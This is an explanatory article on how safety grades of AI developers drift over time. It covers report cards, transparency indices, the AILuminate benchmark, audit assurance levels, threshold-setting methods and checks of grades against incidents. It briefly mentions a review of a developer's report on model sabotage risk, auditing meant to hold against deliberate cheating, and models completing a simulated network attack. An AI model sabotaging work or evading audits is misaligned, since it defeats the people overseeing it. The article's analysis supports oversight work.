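# How safety ratings of AI developers keep, or lose, their meaning over time

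## How AI developers are rated and audited, and what a stable grade means

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published judgement, on an ordered scale such as A to F, of how safely the company builds, tests and releases its AI systems. Non-profit organisations, university groups and industry bodies issue these ratings for customers, journalists, lawmakers and others who cannot look inside the companies themselves. Several of the best-known ratings come out in regular editions, and readers compare each edition with the last. A move from a D to an F means that a company has become less safe only if its earlier conduct would still earn a D in the new edition. It might not, because several things besides the company's conduct can change between editions.

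### From a standard to a grade

Rating bodies differ in method, but they typically produce a grade in six steps. They choose a standard, write indicators, gather evidence, have reviewers score that evidence, combine the scores, and apply thresholds that turn the result into a grade. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a well-documented example from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies.

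The standard is what the rating body counts as good conduct. It can come from law, industry practice, companies' promises, or the body's own view of the dangers. The Institute divides its standard into six domains, which echo the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme. One domain, existential safety, covers how a company prepares for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this. The reviewers found this the weakest domain across the industry, so a body that left it out would probably give the same companies higher averages on the same evidence.

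An indicator is one item on which a rating body scores a company. One of the Institute's 37 indicators is whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to test a model before its public release. Other bodies specify their indicators in more detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which measures what developers disclose, gives every indicator a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. When an indicator is worded more loosely, the score depends more on the scorer's judgment.

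The Institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then read the material. Each graded the domains within their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. Their grading sheets describe the performance each grade requires, regardless of how other companies perform. This is called absolute grading, as opposed to relative grading, which compares a developer with its competitors or with a reference system. The Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat outside testing as decisive while another gives more weight to the company's own tests.

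The Institute converts the letter grades to the grade points used by American universities, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Because each domain makes up one sixth of the total, an indicator tends to count for more in a domain with fewer indicators. For example, existential safety has four and information sharing has ten.

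Grade thresholds, the scores that separate one grade from the next, then convert the average back into a letter. Reviewers have already applied their own thresholds by then, because each had to decide where a C ends and a C+ begins before the grades could be averaged.

### The main kinds of rating

The AI Safety Index is a report card graded by experts, who can judge matters that no automated test measures, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy. The more the grade is based on such matters, the more it depends on the reviewers' judgement.

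The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford and other universities award points on 100 indicators, most of which depend on whether a developer has published a particular piece of information, such as the sources of its training data or its thresholds for risk. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. A developer can earn many of the points by fully describing mediocre practices, so the index measures openness more than safety.

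AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent. It gives each system a large set of hazardous prompts, counts the unsafe answers and sets the grade largely by comparison with reference systems. The grade covers only the system tested, not anything else the company does.

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and handle severe risks from their models. Its ratings cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for one domain of its own ratings but has its own panel do the scoring, so the two organisations can score the same indicators differently.

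Most of these ratings rest largely on public evidence. AILuminate is a partial exception, because its testers observe the system's answers directly. The Institute says that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also concedes that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. A developer that has good safeguards but discloses little may therefore look much like one with no safeguards, which seriously limits what a letter grade can mean even at a single point in time.

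### Evaluation, verification and audit

An audit is meant to reduce this dependence on what companies choose to publish. In January 2026 a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage, of the auditing institute AVERI, proposed a system of audits for the most capable AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes some terms that people in the field often use loosely. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. For example, testing how often a model gives working help with a cyberattack is an evaluation, while checking a company's statement that it ran such a test before release is verification.

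Under one definition, a frontier AI audit is one in which independent outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. This access distinguishes an audit from the ratings described above. An audit does not have to produce a letter grade, whereas a rating is a judgement on an ordered scale, which a rating body can base on public documents, test results or an audit.

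Audits in this full sense hardly existed when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that assessments were one-off and done under confidential contracts. They did count a few early cases, including one in which the research organisation METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

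Because audits can differ so much in depth, the proposal includes a four-level scale for depth, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level indicates how much confidence its findings deserve.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the findings | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information | Some: no glaring problems in what the auditor examined | Most of the company's own statements |
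| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety documents and decision records; interviews across departments | Moderate: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | High: the conclusion is very likely true | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
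| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Very high: the conclusion holds even against a well-funded effort to cheat | That no wholly new method of evasion or unknown cryptographic flaw is at work |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the front, for example any company that has produced, within the past year, a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. They did not consider the two highest levels feasible yet, but guessed that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain,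 are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

The tiers are defined by distance from the state of the art, so a company can leave the group that should have an AAL-2 audit once its competitors move ahead, even if its own practices have not changed.

### Why the depth of an audit can change a grade

A safety grade describes how safe a developer is, while an assurance level describes how far anyone should trust that finding. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A superficial audit could also support a good grade. A reader would therefore be wrong to take "AAL-3" as a mark of quality or "A" as a mark of certainty.

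The two are still connected in practice, because the depth of an audit determines what evidence the reviewers see. A company's written policy might require a safety committee to approve every release, while its staff regularly skip the committee when a deadline is close. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy, talks to a few key people and takes the company's account largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor reads records of actual decisions, interviews staff in several departments and should be able to find gaps between policy and practice. If a rating body grades the company from an AAL-1 audit this year and an AAL-2 audit next year, the grade may well fall even though the company's behavior has not changed.

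Deeper scrutiny can also raise a grade. If a rating body works from public documents and gives little credit for what it cannot see, an auditor with access may find sound practices that the company never described. Because deeper scrutiny can move a grade either way, readers cannot correct for a change in depth by assuming that later grades are harsher.

Audits can also change the conduct they examine. The proposal expects the auditor and the company to work together and allows the company to fix problems before publication, so the published finding may describe the company after repairs that the audit prompted. In that case, some of the difference between two grades is real improvement, and some reflects faults that an earlier, shallower audit would have missed. Readers cannot separate the two if the audit report gives only the final state.

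The proposal would have every audit report state its assurance level and exclusions. If a developer received a B from an AAL-1 audit and then a C from an AAL-2 audit, readers would know that the difference in audit depth may explain the drop, but not how much of it.

### What stability means

A rating is stable if the same underlying conduct has the same probability of each grade at any date. In symbols, let *c* stand for a developer's conduct, *g* for a grade, and *t* and *s* for any two dates. Stability requires

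P(*g* | *c*, at date *t*) = P(*g* | *c*, at date *s*)

for every grade and every kind of conduct. Standard drift, a change over time in the conduct needed to earn a given grade, is a failure of this condition.

The definition uses probabilities because no panel is perfectly repeatable. A developer close to a threshold might have a 60 per cent chance of a C and a 40 per cent chance of a C+, depending on which reviewers read its file and what they notice. If those chances are the same next year, the rating is stable, even though two independent gradings would disagree almost half the time (48 per cent). Two identical letters in a row are only weak evidence of stability, because a developer in the middle of a wide grade band can keep its letter even when the standard changes substantially.

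"Conduct" has to include the systems a developer builds as well as the precautions it takes with them, because AI developers keep building more capable systems. A company that puts last year's safeguards around a much more dangerous model has changed its conduct in the sense that matters for safety. If conduct meant only precautions, a rating body that rightly asked for stronger protection around more capable models would appear to be changing its standard every time a model improved.

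A grade can be stable without being informative. If a rating body always gave every developer a C, its grades would meet the definition of stability, but readers would learn nothing from them. Stability can also conflict with accuracy. A rating body that moves from public documents to audits assesses each company more accurately, but the move also changes the probability of each grade for the same conduct. It is more reasonable to use the better evidence and disclose what changed, and roughly how much it affected grades, than to refuse that evidence to keep grades comparable.

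A grade may stay the same for a year because the company has not changed or because nobody has checked again, so an unchanged grade is not necessarily a stable one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since companies constantly adjust their models, filters and instructions, and the tools the models can use. They propose that findings come with explicit conditions of validity and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Report cards also go out of date, though more slowly. The Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, and the grades in its July 2026 edition are based on evidence up to 3 June. If a company abandoned an important safeguard in August, its grade would be out of date until the next edition, however consistently the reviewers had applied their standard.

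### Splitting a change into five parts

A developer's grade can change because its conduct, the evidence, the indicators, the reviewers or the thresholds have changed. A change in the weights, or in how the rating body combines scores, is treated here as a change in the indicators because it alters how much each item counts.

The Future of Life Institute says that it keeps its indicators largely stable so that its index can track how company practices evolve. The summer 2026 edition still differs from the winter 2025 edition in several ways. Some company conduct changed. The Institute reports that four leading companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger thresholds. The evidence also changed, because the survey now asks companies about their financial and other ties to the outside evaluators they use. The same testing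 arrangement might therefore look less independent in the summer than it did in the winter. The Institute also added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined the review panel.

The thresholds are harder to determine. The Institute's staff gave reviewers an expanded summary of legal duties, including new American state laws, as background for their grading. The Institute says the summary sets no thresholds and encourages reviewers to use it as one reference point among several. But a practice that seemed generous when it was voluntary may seem ordinary once a law requires it, and the reviewers' private sense of a C could then shift without anyone deciding to change it. Because reviewers assign letters directly, the published grades would look the same if the panel had grown more severe, so they cannot confirm or exclude such a shift.

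A company's conduct can be just as difficult to separate from the evidence about it. The developer xAI, whose overall grade fell from D to F, did not return the Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so failing to respond counts against a company's conduct and also leaves the reviewers with less evidence on other indicators. The separation is even harder in a disclosure index, which measures how much companies tell the public. When the transparency index began asking companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They had become more open through a channel that the raters had just created. In 2025 only seven companies sent reports, and the research team gathered the information on the other six itself. Wan and colleagues found that companies that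 prepare their own reports score considerably higher, which they attribute to the effort the companies put in.

An invented case with numbers shows how the parts combine. A developer called Norland scores 71 out of 100 in the first year, when a B starts at 70. In the second year:

- Norland begins to let outside experts test its models before release, which adds 4 points (conduct).
- The rating body replaces an AAL-1 audit with an AAL-2 audit, and the auditor finds that staff skipped a release checklist in both years, which costs 3 points (evidence).
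- A new indicator on incident reporting happens to suit Norland and adds 1 point (indicators).
- A stricter reviewer joins the panel, which costs 2 points (reviewers).
- The rating body raises the start of a B from 70 to 72 (thresholds).

The new score is 71 + 4 − 3 + 1 − 2 = 71. Norland's conduct has improved and its score is unchanged, but its grade has dropped from a B to a C.

Norland's lost points can be divided among their causes, but its lost letter grade cannot. With the old depth of audit, Norland would have scored 74 and received a B. With the old panel it would have scored 73, also a B, and with the old threshold its 71 would have been enough. Reversing any one of these three changes restores the grade, so it is wrong to attribute a third of the lost grade to the auditor. To explain a change of grade, a rating body first has to explain the change in points, by rescoring the same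 developer with one thing altered at a time. Even then, the order of the changes can matter. If the new reviewer is severe mainly about incident reporting, part of the 2 points lost to the new panel appears only after the new indicator is in place.

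## Setting the thresholds between grades

Norland lost its B partly because the rating body raised the minimum score for a B from 70 points to 72. Someone also chose the original 70. A rating body can set a threshold by asking experts which score fits a written description of the grade, by comparing developers with a reference system, or by estimating how much harm a developer's systems are likely to cause. Each method holds something different constant as AI changes, so a developer that changes nothing may keep its grade under one method and lose it under another.

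### Expert judgement against a description

Examination boards have dealt with this problem for decades. A licensing exam for nurses needs a pass mark, and that mark should stand for the same competence every year even though the questions change. Many boards use the Angoff method, which the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. It works as follows:

1. A panel of judges agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
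2. Each judge goes through the exam and estimates, for every question, the probability that the borderline candidate would answer it correctly.
3. The board adds up each judge's probabilities. The sum is the number of marks that this judge expects a borderline candidate to get.
4. The board averages the sums across judges, and the average becomes the pass mark.

In symbols, if judge *j* gives question *i* the probability *p*ᵢⱼ and there are *J* judges, the pass mark is

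(1/*J*) × Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ

Boards often add a second round, in which the judges discuss their estimates, look at how actual candidates did on each question, and revise. The method is meant to keep the borderline candidate's ability the same from year to year while the pass mark changes. If next year's questions are harder, the judges should give lower probabilities, and the pass mark should fall by about as much as the borderline candidate's score.

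A rating body could set the start of a B in the same way. Its judges would first describe a developer that only just deserves a B, for example one that has outsiders test its major models and acts on the results, but has gaps in how it reports problems. They would then consider each indicator and estimate how many out of 100 such developers would satisfy it. Here is an invented case with three judges and five indicators worth one point each:

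| Indicator | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Lets outside experts test models before release | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Publishes results of tests for dangerous abilities | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has a written policy that protects whistleblowers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Reports serious incidents publicly | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
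| **Sum** | **3.5** | **3.0** | **3.7** | **3.4** |

A B starts at 3.4 points, so a developer that satisfies four of the five indicators gets one.

Suppose a new law then requires every developer to publish a framework and report serious incidents. If the judges repeat the exercise, they will probably set both probabilities to 1.0, because even a borderline developer obeys the law. The threshold rises from 3.4 to 4.1, so a developer that satisfies the same four indicators as before no longer gets a B.

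A similar rise would be correct in an exam if the answer to a question leaked, because every candidate would gain a mark without becoming more competent. But reporting incidents is good conduct whether or not a law requires it. A rating body that wants the same conduct to earn the same grade should tell its judges to keep picturing the borderline developer of the first edition. A body that wants a B to mean "does more than the law demands" has good reason to raise the threshold, but it should tell its readers that it is changing the standard.

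The method is also harder to check for developers than for exam candidates. An exam board can compare its judges' estimates with the results of hundreds or thousands of people near the pass mark. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and only one or two of them may be near any threshold. If the judges are wrong about how often a borderline developer reports its incidents, there is little data to correct them.

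Another difference is that companies choose their conduct, and the same managers make many of the choices, so a company that refuses outside testing may also refuse to publish test results. The sum of the judges' probabilities is still the right average score for a borderline developer, because averages add whether or not the items are related. But borderline developers' scores would spread more widely around that average than the judges might expect, and more of them would fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

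A threshold on total points also lets a developer make up for one failure with other successes. In the table above, a company could refuse all outside testing and still earn a B on the other four indicators, even though the judges' description of a B included outside testing. A rating body can prevent this by making some indicators compulsory for a grade.

The Institute's reviewers skip these steps and assign letters directly. This is quicker, but each reviewer's threshold goes unrecorded. An Angoff panel records its estimates, so if the threshold rises by 0.7 points between editions, as in the example, anyone can look up which estimates changed.

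Neither procedure fixes the meaning of the words in the description. Graders interpret a phrase such as "adequate outside testing" partly by what companies currently do. If most large developers start giving testers a month with each model, a week that seemed adequate two years earlier may come to seem inadequate, and absolute grading gradually turns into relative grading. A rating body can resist this by specifying a month in the description, but a precise description goes out of date sooner. A month may be enough to test a chatbot but far too short for a system that carries out long projects by itself.

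### Comparison with a reference system

Relative grading replaces the description with something the rating body can measure. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how MLCommons does this for chat systems. The evaluator, a group of specialised AI models, classifies each of a system's answers to the test prompts as violating MLCommons' safety standard or not. The system's score is the percentage of violating answers. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system, and the ratio determines every grade except the highest. The last three columns of the table below show the percentages of violating answers that each grade would cover with three possible reference systems.

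| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% | Reference at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Over 3 times as many | Over 6% | Over 3% | Over 1.5% |
| Fair | Over 1.5 times as many | 3–6% | 1.5–3% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1–3% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Very Good | Under 0.5 times as many | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.1–0.25% |
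| Excellent | No comparison: under 0.1% of all answers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A system's grade can fall when the reference rate drops, even if its answers stay the same. A system that gives violating answers to 0.9% of the prompts is Very Good against a 2% reference (a ratio of 0.45), Good against a 1% reference (0.9), and Fair against a 0.5% reference (1.8).

The reference is a composite of two real systems. MLCommons picks the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The reference score is the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each type of hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems earn a Good or better, which shows that a Good is achievable with present technology. Buyers can also tell that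 a large commercial system graded Fair produces over one and a half times as many violating answers as a small model they could run themselves.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, and they list "raising the overall safety expectation" among the effects. The standard is therefore meant to become stricter. If older models remain eligible and the prompts stay the same, it cannot become more lenient, because a new model either displaces one of the best two or has no effect.

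The drift can also be sudden, because a single release by another company could change many grades at once. In September 2025, the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covered 15 systems. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. The Very Good systems included Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google. Since the reference score is that of the second-best accessible system, Gemma must have been the best accessible system, with at most half the violations of the runner-up. If a company outside the list had released a small open model as safe as Gemma, and MLCommons had recalculated the reference, Gemma's own score would have become the reference and every relative threshold would have fallen by at least half. Gemma would have dropped to Good, and every Good system with at least three quarters of the old reference's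 violations would have dropped to Fair or lower.

Relative grading helps when the evaluator is imperfect. MLCommons designed its evaluator to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference's score contains the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. The bias would cancel if it multiplied every score by the same factor. If the evaluator instead flags a fixed share of safe answers, it pushes all ratios towards 1. With 5% of safe answers flagged, a system with 0.9% real violations would score about 5.9%, and a reference with 2% would score about 6.9%. The ratio would be 0.85 instead of 0.45, and the system would be graded Good instead of Very Good.

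The Excellent grade has no such protection because its threshold is absolute. If the evaluator wrongly flags one safe answer in 500, a system that never gives an unsafe answer will score 0.2% and miss the grade. An absolute threshold this low can work only if the evaluator is far more accurate or people check the flagged answers.

### What happened to AILuminate's reference

Published thresholds show how lenient a relative grade can be. MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on a system from the French developer Mistral, gives the percentages at which each grade begins for 12 hazards. Dividing these by the multiples gives the percentage of the reference's answers that are violations, which ranges from about 10% for hate to about 30% for indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical or biological ones. A system is rated Good on weapons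 if between 15.1% and 45.2% of its answers are violations. For hate, the range is 4.9% to 14.7%.

Some of these violations are probably safe answers that the evaluator flagged by mistake. Even so, the threshold for weapons is about three times as lenient as the one for hate, because the reference happened to do worse on weapons, though most readers would expect it to be stricter. The Very Good band for weapons runs from 15.1% down to 0.1%, so a developer could cut its violations by almost 99%, from 15% to 0.2%, and keep the same grade for that hazard.

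MLCommons does not appear to have tightened the reference yet. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) dates version 1.1 to February 2025, and that version mainly added French. In June 2026 the MLCommons benchmark page still described version 1.0 of the safety test, with the same five grades and multiples, and mentioned no new reference. The English results of September 2025 still covered only systems from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and kept the original comparison to accessible models "available today". The results tables do not name the two systems behind the reference, so readers cannot tell how old it is.

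If the reference has stayed the same, the English grades are more stable than the design suggests. A fixed reference in effect makes the thresholds absolute. If its violation rate is 2%, for example, "half as many violations as the reference" always means 1%. But the description of the grades becomes less accurate as small models improve. A Good is supposed to show that a system is competitive with today's safest small models, and a reference from 2024 only allows a comparison with those of 2024. MLCommons can keep the description accurate only by updating the reference, which would change the percentages.

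The French results give limited evidence of what happens to grades when the reference does change. In English, Gemma 2 9b was graded Very Good and Mistral Large with a filter on its output was graded Good. In the French table that MLCommons published, Gemma was graded Good and the filtered Mistral system Very Good. It is unclear how much the new reference contributed to this reversal, because the prompts and language also changed and Mistral's system may handle French better. Still, the reversal shows that a grade applies only to a particular test and reference, and readers should not carry it over to another.

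The meaning of a Good is also somewhat unclear. The MLCommons FAQ for version 1.1 describes it in one place as "a competitive level of safety" and in another as "the minimum acceptable level of safety", each time given the current state of the art. A system can fit one description and not the other. If every small open model were dangerous, the best two would still set the reference, and a Good system could be competitive but unacceptable. If all of them became extremely safe, a system with slightly more violations could be acceptable and still get a Fair. Comparing systems can establish the competitive level, but someone has to judge separately what is acceptable.

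### Thresholds based on expected harm

A rating body could ask how much damage a developer's systems are likely to do, instead of relying on the description or the reference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer has to add stronger safeguards. Companies currently write and revise their own thresholds, often in terms that outsiders cannot compare. The paper proposes a common minimum that any company could exceed.

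For each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware, the expected harm in a year is

*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. Anterola and colleagues calculate this once without AI and once with it, take the difference and add the differences for all routes. They then multiply by a number for the release conditions. Public access through an ordinary online interface counts as 1, access restricted to vetted customers as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

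Suppose criminals attempt one kind of fraud 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model helps them make 15,000 attempts and 4% succeed, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model has added $20 million. If the developer restricts access so that exposure is a tenth of the public level, the model adds $2 million instead. A rating body could decide, for example, that a developer loses its B when its systems add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year in total.

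The unit of harm stays constant under this method. When a developer releases a much more capable model with last year's safeguards, *N* or *P* rises and the developer's grade falls, as it should. But *N*, *P* and *h* also depend on people outside the company. If banks improve their defences and halve both success rates, the same model adds $10 million of harm instead of $20 million, and the developer's grade may improve although it has done nothing. Because the grade describes a developer together with its surroundings, it is useful for deciding what to regulate but less useful for judging whether a company has become more careful.

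Anterola and colleagues can put a figure on the harm from cyberattacks because they have at least some data for every term in the calculation. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. To gauge what AI can do, they use tests on a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model in their comparison had completed it. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $67.9 billion of additional harm a year.

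The researchers present this as an illustration, and several of its inputs are weak. The result scales with the $500 billion total, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so uncertainty in that input alone gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion. The researchers chose the split among types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and the numbers for release conditions are their own guesses. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from simple attacks such as phishing and common malware, where AI-based defence is probably most advanced. If defenders cancelled all the harm from these attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

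Uncertainty in an estimate matters more when the estimate is close to the threshold. The proposal sets the threshold at $1 billion, based on the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law. The estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion throughout its range, so that conclusion is fairly robust within the model. The result for restricted access is much less certain. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level under the central estimate of cybercrime costs, 7% under the low estimate and 0.7% under the high estimate. Two rating bodies could therefore use equally defensible inputs and put the same developer on opposite sides of the threshold.

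The benchmark is also not quite comparable with the estimate, because the law concerns damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

Probably for these reasons, they do not base their proposed minimum for cyber risk on the dollar figure. A model would trigger stronger safeguards as soon as it can complete the simulated attack, with a fixed computing budget and a preset number of runs. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This rule is clear and outsiders can check it, but with the type of interval they specify, a single success is still enough to trigger the safeguards. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have about a 40% chance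 of triggering them in a test of ten runs.

Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological weapons. They put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero because such attacks are so rare. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three terms, but there is no record of attacks that could be used to correct their estimates.

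Test scores cannot fill this gap either, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing and preparing the agent, delivering it and avoiding detection. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 50% to 90%, but the attacker has a 1% chance of preparing the agent, the overall chance stays below 1%. Current tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, where models already score highly, and provide little information about the physical and practical stages that limit the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues also warn that these stages are becoming easier as AI design tools and automated laboratories improve, and that an attacker who has several ways to obtain materials is less limited than a simple product suggests.

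They therefore specify that a future threshold would apply when experts' estimates show that AI has multiplied the chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages. No single test yet covers the whole chain, leaves room for higher scores and has been validated across companies. In trials at Anthropic, participants with Claude Opus 4 produced protocols that scored 1.82 times as high, and those with Opus 4.5 produced protocols that scored 1.97 times as high. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 may be noise. A rating body that set a grade threshold at 2.0 would be relying on a difference that nobody can yet measure reliably.

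For AI systems that do AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum that fits the published thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, instead of basing the threshold on expected harm. Faster AI progress could make many other dangers worse, but it has no single route to damage and no precedent from which to estimate the harm. A model would cross the threshold by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. An assessor measures progress with benchmark scores, establishes the normal trend and checks whether a model has broken it.

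This is a relative threshold, and the trend has the same role as AILuminate's reference. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises by 10 points a year. The threshold is then 50 points a year, or 12.5 points in three months. If progress doubles and an assessor recalculates the trend as 20 points a year, the threshold becomes 100. Progress of between 50 and 100 points a year would then no longer require stronger safeguards. To prevent this, the assessor would have to fix the baseline period in advance.

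### Whether test scores track harm

Grades based on tests are harder to defend because a lower rate of unsafe answers does not reliably mean less harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that this link is usually weak. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a simple proportion, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity levels. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

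One reason is that benchmarks rarely reflect how often people ask for each kind of harmful content. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of real conversations in their data, and hateful or toxic ones 0.14%. The estimated frequency of a harmful exchange is therefore about 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates.

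The adjustment accounts for how often violations occur but not how severe they are. One answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more damage than thousands of insults. AILuminate's overall score accounts for neither frequency nor severity. MLCommons uses 1,000 official prompts for each of the 12 hazards in each language and counts every violating answer equally. A system could fail on 50 more weapons prompts and 50 fewer defamation prompts and keep the same overall score. MLCommons also publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which can reveal such a shift if it is large enough to cross a threshold. It warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness.

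Weighting a grade by how often users make each type of request would make it reflect actual harm more closely, but also make it less stable. If more people began to ask a model about self-harm, its weighted score would get worse even if its answers stayed the same. A rating body could publish the unweighted rate as a measure of the system and the weighted rate as an estimate of its effects, so that readers can tell which one changed.

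### Checking grades against outcomes

The most direct way to test a threshold is to compare how many serious incidents developers on either side of it go on to have. If developers with a B have as many as developers with a C, the threshold does not separate safer companies from more dangerous ones. This test is difficult because it requires a lot of data.

Suppose that a developer with a B has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year and a developer with a C has a 2% chance. A researcher wants at most a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding the real one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of developer-years needed for each grade, where one developer-year is one company observed for one year:

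*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The researcher needs about 2,300 developer-years with a B and as many with a C. If nine companies were split evenly between the two grades, this would take more than 500 years. The actual number is higher because the formula treats each developer-year as independent. A company with a poor safety culture this year will probably have one next year, and developers that use similar methods can share the same flaw.

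Credit rating agencies are in a much better position. The largest rate thousands of borrowers and have default records going back decades. Defaults are also fairly clear, dated events, whereas people can disagree about whether an AI incident was serious and whether the developer was responsible. An agency with 2,300 borrowers in each of two neighbouring grades would collect as many observations in one year as the AI researcher collects in five centuries. One year would not be enough in practice, because defaults cluster in recessions, but an agency can check over many years whether borrowers with lower grades consistently default more often.

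Long records help only if the grades keep their meaning. A researcher who combines ten years of Bs assumes that a B described similar conduct in the first year and the tenth. If the threshold moved in between, the record mixes two groups, and comparisons based on it are harder to interpret. Small samples and drifting standards therefore make each other worse. A rating body with small samples needs many years of data to test its thresholds, and the longer it waits, the more likely the thresholds are to have changed.

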